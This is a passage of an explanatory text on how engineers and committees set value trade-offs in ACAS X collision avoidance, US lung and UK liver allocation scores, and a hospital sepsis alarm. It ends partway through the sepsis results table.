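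Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system assumes both aircraft will continue in a straight line and calculates when they will be closest. If that moment is near and the gap will be small, it issues an advisory. To choose between a climb and a descent, it projects a standard version of each, allowing five seconds for the pilots to react, and selects the one that leaves the larger vertical gap. It then picks the gentlest advisory in that direction that still gives enough room. Many further rules cover exceptions, such as when to reverse an advisory that is no longer working.

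Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots follow its instructions. It also produces many false alarms. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports that more than 80% of its alerts concern aircraft that are safely and intentionally separated. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) traces about half of the alerts recorded around US airports to a normal procedure in which aircraft pass 500 feet above or below each other.

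Each threshold in TCAS is a value trade-off between missed conflicts and false alarms. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, a 2010 report for the FAA by Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, describes TCAS as containing "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". An engineer who wanted fewer false alarms had no complete record of whether a threshold guarded against a known danger or was left over from an abandoned idea. The rules also interacted, so correcting one could cause problems elsewhere. Version 7.1 made few changes but took almost six years to develop and validate.

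### From penalties to a lookup table

Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed that engineers describe how aircraft move and how bad each outcome is, instead of writing rules for when to alert. A computer would then derive the best advice for every situation.

For vertical advisories, ACAS X describes a situation with five variables: the height difference between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the advisory already in force, and the time left until they lose horizontal separation. It can issue any of the advisories that TCAS gives, or none. A probabilistic model gives the chance of each situation that could follow, allowing for random changes in the other aircraft's vertical speed and for differences in how quickly pilots respond.

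The largest penalty is for a near mid-air collision, which means passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. (Researchers estimate that fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.) Smaller penalties apply to issuing an advisory, strengthening it and reversing it. The 2010 report uses a simpler version with only two penalties:

cost of an encounter = C + λA

Here C is 1 if a near-collision happens and 0 if not, A is 1 if the system issues an advisory and 0 if not, and λ (lambda) is the penalty for an advisory.

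The computer starts at the moment when the aircraft pass each other, because the penalty for every situation is known then, and works backwards one second at a time. At each step, it calculates and stores the expected penalty for each action by averaging over what could happen next, assuming that the actions with the lowest expected penalties will follow. It continues until the table covers every situation. Even the simplified problem in the 2010 report had 2.14 million situations. In flight, ACAS X cannot measure its situation exactly, so every second it averages the stored penalties over the situations that fit its sensor readings and selects the action with the lowest average.

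In this invented example, another aircraft is converging and will pass in 30 seconds. It has a 90% chance of leveling off soon, which would remove the danger. If it is still converging at 20 seconds, the risk of a near-collision is 30% without an advisory and 2% with one. An advisory at 30 seconds would leave a risk of 0.1%.

The calculation starts at 20 seconds, with λ at 0.01. If the other aircraft is still converging, the expected loss is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 with an advisory and 0.30 with silence, so the advisory is better. At 30 seconds, the probability that the aircraft will still be converging at 20 seconds is 0.1, so waiting has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003. An immediate advisory has an expected loss of 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011, so it is better to wait. With λ at 0.001, an immediate advisory is slightly better, with an expected loss of 0.002 compared with 0.0021 for waiting.

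| Penalty for an advisory (λ) | Expected cost of advising at 30 seconds | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0110 | 0.0030 | Wait |
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | Advise |

Over 1,000 such encounters, waiting produces 100 advisories and 2 near-collisions, while advising at once produces 1,000 advisories and 1 near-collision. Whether preventing one near-collision justifies 900 more advisories is a value judgement. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that λ "depends on the preference of the evaluators of the system", and set it arbitrarily at 0.1 for their demonstration. Michael Castle, an FAA contract engineer, used 0.01 when he explained ACAS X at a 2014 safety forum that Rosenkrans covered.

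The choice of λ depends partly on facts. Castle pointed out that a system that alerted constantly would in theory keep aircraft apart perfectly. In practice, pilots who hear too many false alarms may stop trusting the system, which protects them only if they obey it. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. Researchers could in principle measure how much obedience falls as false alarms increase. But the main ACAS X comparisons assumed a standard pilot response, so the penalty had to cover lost trust as well as disrupted traffic, and setting its size still required judgement.

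The penalties can also produce behaviour that few people would have written as a rule. In the 2010 demonstration, when two aircraft were at nearly the same height and within seconds of passing, the computed table recommended no advisory. The simulated pilot took five seconds to react, so an advisory would have come too late to help and would only have added a penalty. A passenger might prefer any chance of escape. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that allowing for some pilots who react immediately could restore the advisory.

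### Nine rounds of adjustment

Holland and colleagues spent 15 months adjusting the penalties over nine rounds. In each round, they computed a new table and tested it on millions of simulated encounters and more than 100,000 real ones recorded around US airports. They then ranked the table's faults and changed the penalties to correct them.

In the first round, ACAS X reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS, including ten times in 21 seconds in one encounter. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made it infinite for any reversal after the first in the same encounter. No probability of a collision can outweigh an infinite penalty, as it could a large finite one. Uber's one-second braking delay also applied no matter how likely a collision was. The ACAS X team had a better reason for its rule, since the ten reversals had failed to resolve the encounter and would have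 bewildered a real crew, but a second reversal might still save the aircraft in rare encounters.

The team also had to make ACAS X perform at least as well as TCAS on every measure. This requirement avoids many arguments because nobody has to accept more of one harm to reduce another. But it makes TCAS the baseline, including the thresholds that nobody could still justify, and it doesn't settle how to divide the improvement between fewer collisions and fewer alarms. After the ninth round, the simulated results were as follows.

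| Measure | Change from TCAS to ACAS X |
|---|---|
| Near-collisions, as a share of those that would happen without any system | 3.60% to 1.48% |
| All advisories | Down 59% |
| Disruptive advisories, such as climb or descend | Down 28% |
| Reversals | Down 65% |
| Advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude | Down 53% |
| Strengthened advisories | Up 6% |

Some figures vary within the paper, which elsewhere gives the fall in all advisories as 50%, but the improvement is large either way. Strengthened advisories became more common because ACAS X starts with the gentlest advisory that should work and strengthens it if necessary, whereas TCAS often starts with a disruptive one and weakens it later. Most pilots would probably welcome that trade-off, but it breaks the rule about every measure.

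The 1.48% includes near-collisions that ACAS X failed to prevent and others that it caused, for example by moving an aircraft into another's path. Both kinds became rarer, but Holland and colleagues say that those a system causes typically receive more attention in the analysis. Many people would agree that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, but that is a value judgement, and a formula that only counted near-collisions would leave it out.

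### Inferring the weights from experts' choices

Adjusting penalties by hand was slow, so the engineers wanted a computer to search for good combinations. Evaluating one combination took more than 20 minutes on a large computing cluster, and the search needed a single score to compare them by. Lepird (2015), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, a master's thesis at MIT that the FAA's TCAS office sponsored, used a weighted sum:

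u = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … = Σ pᵢuᵢ

Each uᵢ grades a finished design on one measure, such as its rate of near-collisions, and each weight pᵢ is the importance of reaching the target for that measure. The weights are separate from the penalties inside the design, which the computer varies in search of a better score. A suitable grade for a measure that should be low is

uᵢ = exp(−(mᵢ/tᵢ)²)

where mᵢ is the measured rate and tᵢ is the target. This gives 1 for a rate of zero, 0.37 for a rate on target and 0.02 for twice the target. The thesis prints the formula without the minus sign, which would make the grade rise as near-collisions increased. Either the sign dropped out or the program treated the total as a cost to minimise.

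Few people can say offhand whether a weight should be 0.6 or 0.9. Comparing two designs is easier, so preference elicitation asks an expert which is better, or whether they are equally good, and infers the weights from the answers. *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (2019) notes that the expert also does not need to demonstrate the ideal flight path, which can be difficult in a complicated encounter.

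Suppose design A has grades of 0.9 for near-collisions and 0.3 for alerts, while design B has 0.7 and 0.6. Someone who prefers B judges that 0.7p₁ + 0.6p₂ is greater than 0.9p₁ + 0.3p₂, where p₁ is the weight on near-collisions and p₂ is the weight on alerts. So p₂ must be more than two thirds of p₁, or above 0.4 if the two weights add up to 1.

Experts make slips and contradict themselves, so Lepird's program treats each such answer as evidence rather than proof. It starts with a probability distribution over possible weights, whose average is the engineers' initial guess. After each answer, a Bayesian update raises the probability of the weights that make that answer likely and lowers the probability of the rest. The program then selects the next pair of designs whose comparison should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In tests with simulated experts whose true weights Lepird knew,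 this method's estimates were closer to those weights than the alternatives' estimates, even when the simulated experts made mistakes.

A small test with one real expert used only two measures, near-collisions and alerts. Their initial weights were 0.990 and 0.010. After several comparisons, the inferred weights were 0.508 and 0.492. With the initial weights, the search focused so heavily on safety that it neglected needless alerts. With the inferred weights, it found designs closer to what the expert wanted.

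The expert still considered a near-collision far worse than an alert, because the weights apply to reaching each target and alerts are thousands of times more common. Suppose, with invented targets, that the designers aim for 5 near-collisions and 40,000 alerts per 100,000 encounters. With equal weights, cutting near-collisions from 10 to 5 is worth as much as cutting alerts from 80,000 to 40,000, so one near-collision counts as much as 8,000 alerts. With the initial weights, it would count as much as 792,000. The initial guess therefore gave near-collisions almost 100 times as much weight, relative to alerts, as the expert's own choices did.

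### Five designs and twelve measures

In the full exercise, the computer varied eight penalties over several weeks and scored each design on twelve measures. Lepird then presented five of the best designs to the FAA, the European air traffic research programme SESAR, potential vendors and pilot associations, and asked which they preferred. The table shows half of the results.

| Measure | Weight before | Weight after | Average value before | Average value after |
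|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0750 | 0.0540 | 0.00002567 | 0.00002566 |
| 2 | 0.2250 | 0.0932 | 0.000002227 | 0.000002228 |
| 3 | 0.1225 | 0.1472 | 0.4977 | 0.4657 |
| 6 | 0.0175 | 0.1190 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 11 | 0.1000 | 0.0500 | 0.1264 | 0.0123 |
| 12 | 0.0500 | 0.2320 | 0.0147 | 0.0143 |

The experts also said that measures 1 and 2 were better than they had expected. They wanted measures 3 and 4 to improve, at the expense of 1 and 2 if necessary, and said that measure 12 needed improvement. The inferred weights moved in the directions they had asked for, and in the next search measures 3, 4 and 12 improved by about 6%, 8% and 3%.

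Lepird warns that some improvement was likely whatever the weights, because the second search began where the first had stopped. A proper comparison would also have continued the search with the old weights, but the team lacked the computing time and staff. The table is another reason for caution, because measure 11 improved tenfold although its weight had halved, and measure 6 got slightly worse although its weight had risen almost sevenfold (assuming lower is better for these measures too). The exercise is stronger evidence that committees can express their priorities in this way than that doing so improves the system.

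The method also merges everyone's answers as if they came from one person who is sometimes inconsistent. If vendors want one balance and pilots another, the program treats their disagreement as random error and produces a balance somewhere between theirs. A group that answers more questions gets more influence. The method therefore determines how much a vendor's preference counts relative to a pilot's, which is a question of legitimacy, without anyone having to discuss it.

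Lepird handled traffic alerts with a different method, which needs no weights. The main conflict was between issuing fewer alerts and having fewer surprise advisories, which are instructions to manoeuvre with less than six seconds' warning. A program found the designs that could not improve on one without getting worse on the other, and FAA experts chose among them after seeing what each would sacrifice. In the first set of designs, ACAS X could match TCAS on the number of traffic alerts only by issuing about three times as many surprise advisories. Changing an "and" to an "or" in the alert rule improved the whole set, and the design the experts chose had 14% fewer alerts than TCAS and the same number of surprise advisories. If the committee had debated the balance before that correction, it would have been arguing over an unnecessary sacrifice. However, the method is hard to extend to twelve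 measures, because the number of designs to compare grows exponentially.

### The names that the thesis withheld

Lepird identified the twelve measures only by number, to avoid "putting our sponsor's priorities on public trial". The sponsor was an office of the FAA, a public agency responsible for flight safety.

Readers can therefore find out that the weight of measure 2 fell from 0.225 to 0.093, but not what measure 2 is. Measures 1 and 2 may be safety measures, because their values, about 26 and 2 in a million, are far lower than the others and close to the near-collision rates in the small test. If they are, then the experts told the designers that they could give up some safety, if necessary, for improvements elsewhere.

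That may have been a sound judgement. Both measures were already better than expected and in the end hardly changed. An official might reasonably fear headlines about regulators trading lives for quieter cockpits, and experts may speak more freely in private. But the thesis could have named the measures while keeping individual answers confidential. Holland and colleagues had published results for named measures two years earlier, so the omission hid only the priorities, which people outside the committee would most need to know to object.

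Lepird does not list passengers among the groups consulted. Pilots can partly represent them, since they die in the same crashes, but unlike passengers, pilots also hear every false alarm. A passenger might want a lower penalty on alerts than a pilot would, or might defer to the pilot after learning that needless alarms erode trust. Lepird reports no attempt to find out in the thesis, though researchers have surveyed the general public about self-driving cars.

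### How a design becomes a standard

Collision avoidance needs common rules more than most technologies do, because two aircraft from different countries and manufacturers must not both climb to avoid each other. Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, develop these rules jointly. Their committees include regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, system designers and the unions of pilots and air traffic controllers. The ACAS X team regularly reported its safety and alerting results to the committees, and other members often ran their own evaluations. The bodies publish a standard only once the committees reach consensus. This probably gives pilots real influence, because a system is of little use if they refuse to follow it.

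According to Katz and colleagues, the published standard sets out the system's goals, operating environment, required performance and tests, and includes the decision logic as program code. The FAA and its European counterpart then issue orders that allow manufacturers to build compliant equipment. Before ACAS X reached that stage, its developers flew 279 scripted encounters and ran a nine-month trial in ordinary US airspace, which led to further changes to the traffic alerts and tracking software.

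Engineers outside the design team can therefore work out how ACAS X will respond to a given encounter, which outsiders could not do with Uber's software. Katz and colleagues do not mention the penalties, or the reasons for them, among the standard's contents. The table is also hard to interpret. Kochenderfer and colleagues warned in 2010 that an engineer might not be able to understand such logic directly, so the safety community would need confidence in the method that generated it. An engineer could read a TCAS rule without knowing the reason for it, whereas somebody who has only the ACAS X table must work backwards to find the reason for an advisory, which lies in the penalties.

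### The one-in-a-billion target

Aviation regulators have a separate, better-known acceptance criterion for equipment failures. A catastrophic failure, meaning one that would usually destroy the aircraft and kill many people, should happen no more than about once per billion flight hours.

European regulators' guidance on large aircraft explains where the number came from. Historical records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. Roughly a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours, came from failures in aircraft systems, and regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. But engineers can't check a design against that total until they have analysed every system on the aircraft. The regulators therefore assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and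 gave each an equal share of the total, which is one per billion flight hours.

The target applies to each type of failure, so the risk for the whole aircraft can be about 100 times higher. The world's jet airliners fly more than 75 million hours a year. If every airliner had 100 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, the fleet would suffer seven or eight catastrophic accidents a year. Showing that an aircraft meets the target depends heavily on analysis, because one aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours. The target also applies only to failures that somebody has classed as catastrophic, which is why the assumed reaction time of pilots mattered so much for MCAS.

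The number combines an old accident rate, a decision not to exceed it and an assumption chosen for convenience. It is still useful as a criterion because it gives every manufacturer the same limit, and engineers can test a design against it without deciding again how safe flying should be.

A limit on catastrophic failures cannot determine how ACAS X should balance collisions against false alarms, because it does not limit false alarms. A collision-avoidance system can work exactly as designed and still issue an unhelpful advisory. This is one reason for comparing ACAS X with TCAS. Jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, but that figure reflects air traffic control and flight planning as well as the warning system, which matters only when the other protections have failed.

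### What the committees gained and lost

Committees were much more consistent than separate companies. Manufacturers of ACAS X equipment use the same table, so the balance between collisions and false alarms does not depend on who made the unit. Consistency across kinds of aircraft is weaker. US rules require TCAS on turbine aircraft with more than 30 seats or above 15 tonnes, but private and other small aircraft mostly fly without it. In the US, these smaller aircraft have about one mid-air collision per 4 million flight hours, 160 times the airliner rate, partly because they lack such equipment.

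The committees took years to reach agreement. The FAA began formal research on ACAS X in 2009, and in 2014 it did not expect the final standard until 2018. ACAS X should be quicker to revise than TCAS, because engineers can change a penalty and compute a new table, but the new table still needs testing and approval.

No individual chose the weights that Lepird inferred, and it would be hard to hold dozens of experts accountable for an average of their answers. But the FAA must approve the equipment, and TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they issue a resolution advisory. Regulators, airlines and researchers use these reports to look for faults. This monitoring had shown how common needless alerts at 500 feet were, which allowed Holland and colleagues to target them.

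One of the older trade-offs came under scrutiny after a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that the jet's TCAS had worked as designed but could not issue resolution advisories at such a low altitude. Near the ground, an instruction to descend is dangerous and any advisory may disrupt a landing. After early trials of TCAS, its developers raised the altitude below which it stays silent, accepting less protection there in exchange for fewer unwanted alerts.

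According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the investigators also concluded that newer versions of ACAS X could have significantly reduced the risk. But someone has to choose an altitude limit for these versions too. A bill in Congress proposed that the FAA evaluate the "feasibility" of lowering the limit in the airliner version, and the NTSB objected that this did not fully implement its recommendation. The FAA was to consult industry and labour, much the same groups that had shaped the earlier decisions.

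## How do medical institutions decide who is treated first and when an alarm sounds?

Hospitals and transplant services make value trade-offs among patients they already know, whereas the ACAS X committees chose weights for future collisions involving people they could not identify. When there are fewer organs or machines than patients, treating one person sooner means treating another later or not at all. Hospitals and transplant services now use scores for much of this ranking, and hospitals use similar scores to determine which patients on a ward set off an alarm.

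### The Seattle committee

Until 1960, chronic kidney failure was fatal. That year Belding Scribner, a doctor at the University of Washington, devised a shunt, a tube that stayed in the patient's arm so that staff could repeatedly connect it to an artificial kidney. An outpatient centre opened in Seattle in January 1962, but dialysis was extremely expensive and, according to University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*, many people still considered it experimental. The centre could treat only a few of the patients who needed it.

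Doctors first ruled out anyone who was medically unsuitable. A seven-member Admissions and Policies Committee, mostly people with no medical training, then chose among the rest. Shana Alexander described its work in *Life* in November 1962, in an article reprinted by NephJC, an online journal club for kidney specialists. About one patient in 50 could have a place, and the committee had by then chosen five times. Members told Alexander that they considered age, marital status, number of dependants, income, education, occupation and "future potential". In the Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death*, John Darrah, a Lutheran pastor, recalled that his first response to the invitation was "I do not choose to play God", but he went to the first meeting.

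The committee had some criteria, although people often say it had none. Northwest Kidney Centers, the centre's successor, maintains in *Magic Moment* that members followed strict criteria. They turned down Caroline Helm, a local high-school student, because she was under 18 and her kidney disease came from lupus. Scribner deeply disagreed, and Helm became the centre's first home dialysis patient. But the committee published no rule for choosing between, say, a parent of four and a promising student who had both passed the medical screening. The lawyers David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier complained in 1968 that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys" and that the committee's members were measuring people against their own middle-class values.

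The committee continued to choose patients after it was exposed. It stopped in 1971 because insurance and public funds could by then pay for every patient whom doctors referred. In 1972, Congress extended Medicare to almost everyone with kidney failure. Over time, the publicity made social worth a disreputable reason for treating someone and helped turn bioethics into a profession.

### Accountability for reasonableness

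The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a test for decisions like Seattle's in *Limits to Health Care* (1997). They were writing about US health insurers, which have to refuse some treatments. Reasonable people disagree about whether to help the sickest first or those who would gain most, and no argument seems likely to settle this soon. Daniels and Sabin therefore asked what sort of process the losers could accept as fair. They called their answer accountability for reasonableness, and it has four conditions:

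- **Relevance:** the decision rests on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources.
- **Publicity:** the decider publishes the decision and the reasons for it.
- **Appeal and revision:** people can challenge a decision, and the decider changes the policy when better evidence or arguments appear.
- **Enforcement:** somebody makes sure that the decider meets the other three conditions.

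The Seattle committee failed at least the last three. Whether it failed on relevance is more debatable, because some fair-minded people think a patient's young children should count.

The test can rule out a reason, such as a patient's income, but it doesn't determine how much weight an acceptable reason should get in a score. Two committees could meet all four conditions and still disagree, with one giving the distance between donor and patient 10% of the total score and the other 15%. This was the difference in dispute in US lung allocation.

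### How the US lung score works

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), supervised by the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), sets the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States. It adopted "continuous distribution" first for lungs, presenting it as a way to remove hard boundaries (OPTN, 2021). Previously, a patient just outside a circle around the donor hospital ranked below patients inside it. Since March 2023, distance has been one factor in a composite allocation score, which a computer calculates for every candidate whenever lungs become available. The weights below come from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

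| Part of the score | Maximum points until May 2026 | Maximum points since 7 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant (fewer days, more points) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type, antibodies and height that rule out many donors | 15 | 14.17 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 |
| Has donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
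| Placement efficiency (distance from the donor) | 10 | 15 |

These criteria do not include jobs or dependants. The closest to Seattle's social criteria is the credit given to patients who have donated an organ in the past.

People chose the score's components, their weights and the curve that turns each measurement into points, so the score is not machine learning in the usual sense. The two survival estimates come from conventional regression models, whose form statisticians chose before fitting them to data from past patients.

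OPTN's lung committee asked for public feedback on the design from August to October 2020. To find the weights, OPTN ran several rounds of what Valapour and colleagues call revealed preference analysis, which infers weights from people's choices. Lepird did much the same for ACAS X, and other researchers have done it with the public for kidney exchange. The analysis produced weights of 15% for biology and 20% for patient access, the category that covers children and past donors, though the final weight for access was 25%. The committee wanted to know what different weights would do before it settled those for urgency, survival after transplant and efficiency, so the researchers simulated how several combinations would affect deaths, survival and transplant programmes. This order seems sensible because someone may sincerely prefer a weight but change their mind when a simulation shows how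 many people would die under it.

The score seems to have worked fairly well. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review co-written by a former chair of the lung committee, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no loss in short-term survival after transplant. It also reports that patients with blood type O and those with many antibodies are still at a disadvantage. Transplant rates for blood type O fell unexpectedly soon after the launch, and OPTN raised the points for that group in September 2023. The revision took about six months, which is quick for a national rule.

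### The committee that voted for no change

In October 2025 HRSA reported that coordinators were increasingly offering lungs out of the order set by the score, and that the increase coincided with the new system. Pollack and colleagues' kidney system deals with the same practice. At the lung committee's meeting on 17 November, an HRSA representative said that about 15% of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024. One suspected cause was that the score spread the top candidates across many hospitals. A committee member calculated that if the first reply takes an hour and each candidate after that takes half an hour, working through the top 20 places takes at least 11 hours.

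OPTN's board had told the committee to find a remedy, and the committee looked at three new curves for distance points, each at several weights. Under the curve that later became policy, a hospital 1,000 nautical miles away gets only a quarter of the efficiency points. In simulations at a weight of 15%, lungs travelled about 100 nautical miles less, and the median number of hospitals among the first 25 places fell from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, within the margin of error. Children and short patients, many of them women, looked likely to get slightly fewer transplants.

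Out-of-sequence offers were already falling by then, perhaps because HRSA was watching. According to the OPTN (2025) meeting summary, 12 members recommended no change while monitoring continued, and none recommended a new curve. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on acting. Nine picked the quarter-points curve at 15%, and three abstained.

Three days later the board adopted that fallback as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2. In its summary, also from OPTN (2025), the board described the fall in out-of-sequence offers as significant and said lungs were approaching their pre-2023 level. Board members worried that the improvement would last only as long as the scrutiny did. Public comment came only after the decision, and the new weights took effect on 7 May 2026.

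An invented example shows how much the change can matter. Two adults with blood type O are waiting for the same lungs. Without a transplant, patient A would live an average of 100 of the next 365 days, and patient B 300. With one, A would live an average of 1,300 of the next 1,826 days (five years), and B 1,450. A's hospital is 800 nautical miles from the donor, and B's is 40. Neither patient gets points for any other factor.

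Under the current rules, the points for urgency are 23.61 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1)/24, where d is the number of days the patient would live in the next year without a transplant. These points rise faster as death gets closer. The points for survival after a transplant are 23.61 × s/1,826, where s is the number of days lived in the five years after the transplant. The old rules used the same two formulas with 25 in place of 23.61.

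| Points | A, old rules | B, old rules | A, current rules | B, current rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 9.74 | 0.81 | 9.20 | 0.76 |
| Survival after a transplant | 17.80 | 19.85 | 16.81 | 18.75 |
| Blood type | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.72 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency | 7.69 | 9.99 | 6.75 | 14.76 |
| Total | 40.23 | 35.65 | 37.48 | 38.99 |

The old rules give the lungs to A, who is much closer to death, and the current rules give them to B. Public argument has concentrated on the weight, which OPTN raised from 10% to 15%, but in this example B overtakes A only when the higher weight is combined with the steeper distance curve. Under the old rules, B's advantage from living nearby was 2.3 points. Raising the weight alone would have increased it to about 3.5, and steepening the curve alone to about 5.3, neither of which is enough to put B first. The two changes together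 increase it to 8. OPTN published the curve as well as the percentages, but anyone who looked only at the percentages would have missed much of the value trade-off.

### Did the lung decision meet the four conditions?

OPTN was more open than any aviation body or car company discussed so far. Anyone can read the formulas, the modelling results, the committee's doubts and the number of votes on each side. But the web page that invited comments, *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, listed the old weights as "current" even though the new ones were already in force.

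The reasons for the change were also relevant. A list that coordinators ignore protects nobody, and a fair-minded patient could accept some loss of priority in return for a list that coordinators follow. But the board lacked good evidence that the change would make them follow it. In the committee's discussion, a representative of the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses the network's data, agreed that wider sharing and out-of-sequence offers are associated, but warned that giving efficiency more weight might make the problem worse.

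The process looks weakest in appeal and revision. Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution, pointed out in a public comment that a measure which can wait almost six months is hard to call an emergency. He would have taken the points for efficiency entirely from children's points, cutting those from 20 to 15. His claim that no adult could overtake a child with 15 points is too strong, since urgency alone can separate two patients by more than that. But his proposal is a real alternative, and a consultation before the vote could have tested it. The directors of the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital objected that hospitals unwilling to send teams long distances can already filter out distant offers, so there was no need to penalise those that are willing.

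Some objections went further than the evidence. The Lung Transplant Foundation told patients on its campaign page, *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), that modelling suggested more deaths among high-risk candidates, but the increase the committee saw was small enough to be due to chance. The board took 1.39 points from urgency and the rest of the five from other parts of the score, although several commenters believed all five came from urgency. The professional criticism was more careful. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, which the foundation quotes, argued that OPTN had not rigorously shown either that the problem existed or that the remedy would work.

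The change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently, and OPTN promised monthly figures by age, height, blood type and region. An HRSA representative thought two months would be enough to show results. The registry's representative was more doubtful, because so few patients die on the list that a real increase could take much longer to show up, and because patients who wait longer may survive to transplant but be much sicker by then. The expiry date is a weaker safeguard if the board can't tell by then whether the change did harm.

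Comments closed on 3 July 2026. In its August update, HRSA (2026) reported no decision on the lung weights and said the board would meet at the end of September.

The dispute has also delayed OPTN's plan to move other organs to continuous distribution after lungs. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) explains that the agency ordered a pause until out-of-sequence offers were addressed. Board members discussed lifting the pause when they voted on lungs. HRSA has since said it expects broader policy work to resume once it awards a contract to support the committees, and its August update announced no new score for any other organ.

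### The UK liver score

Britain's system for allocating donated livers shows how a committee can choose a goal openly and then find that a technical setting has changed its meaning. In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, began matching livers to adults nationally instead of regionally. According to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the aim was to give each liver to the patient who would benefit most, and so gain more years of life and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

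The transplant benefit score estimates that benefit. One regression model predicts how long a patient would live without a transplant, and another predicts how long the same patient would live with this particular liver. The score is the difference:

benefit = expected survival with the transplant − expected survival without it

*National Liver Offering Scheme introduced*, a guide from the patient charity PSC Support, explains that the calculation uses features of both the patient, such as age and blood test results, and the donor. Like the lung score, the calculation relies on conventional statistics rather than what most people would call machine learning.

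Both predictions stop at five years, so a 30-year-old who might live for decades with a new liver gets credit for five years at most. In an invented example, this patient would live an average of 2.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.6 with one, a benefit of 2.1 years. A 65-year-old would live 1.5 years without and 4.2 with, a benefit of 2.7, so the liver goes to the older patient. Over a whole lifetime, though, the 30-year-old might gain 25 years and the 65-year-old 10.

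Most transplant patients survive for most of the five years, so the first half of the formula differs little between them. The ranking therefore depends largely on who would die soonest without a transplant, and older patients tend to die sooner. The scheme was presented as a way to maximise life-years, but it mostly came closer to helping the sickest first. Either aim is defensible, but patients had heard only about maximising life-years.

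Doctors found the problem by checking the score's output against patients they knew. Attia and colleagues wrote to *The Lancet* in 2023 that some of the score's results were implausible, and called for more transparency. Later that year, the *Financial Times* reported on young patients whom the system repeatedly passed over. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (2024), Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and colleagues traced much of the effect to the five-year limit. NHS Blood and Transplant had published how the score worked, but patients would not see from a long list of coefficients that being 30 is a disadvantage, and apparently many doctors didn't see it either.

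The score's defenders have a reasonable case. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia et al., 2024) also reports that after the score was introduced, livers moved from younger to older patients, death rates on the waiting list became more equal across ages, and short-term deaths on the list fell. If the goal is to protect patients of all ages equally from dying on the list, the scheme was succeeding. A horizon longer than five years would depend on less reliable predictions, and it would favour the young so heavily that many older patients might never get a liver. Somebody has to choose a horizon, and five years may be a good compromise. But the choice looked like a statistical detail, so nobody had to defend it to the people it affected.

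NHS Blood and Transplant, which is accountable for the scheme, updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022 but kept the five-year limit. It then set up a review. The British Liver Trust told patients that the review would decide whether to keep or change the scheme, and would include the views of patients and the public as well as clinicians. The recommendations were to go to NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director and senior managers, who have the final say.

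The review is now complete. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* announced that the work was moving to implementation under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. Rowe, a liver specialist, was one of Attia's co-authors, so a published critic of the score is helping to implement the changes. This is a good sign for the appeal and revision condition, but reaching this stage took more than seven years from the scheme's launch. OPTN took six months to correct its points for blood type O, probably because it was already tracking transplant rates by blood type and only had to raise a number.

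### The sepsis alarm

Hospital alarms rarely get much public discussion. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. It can kill within hours, and early antibiotics help. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic patient records, built a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals used it. The first version was a form of regression that automatically adjusts how much each variable counts, so it sits near the border between conventional statistics and machine learning.

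In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospital. They compared the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 with what happened to the patients, and counted an alarm whenever the score reached 6.

| Result at a threshold of 6 | Hospital stays |
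|---|---|
| All stays | 38,455 |
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Stays that set off an alarm | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases caught | 843 (33%) |
| Sepsis cases missed | 1,709 (67%) |
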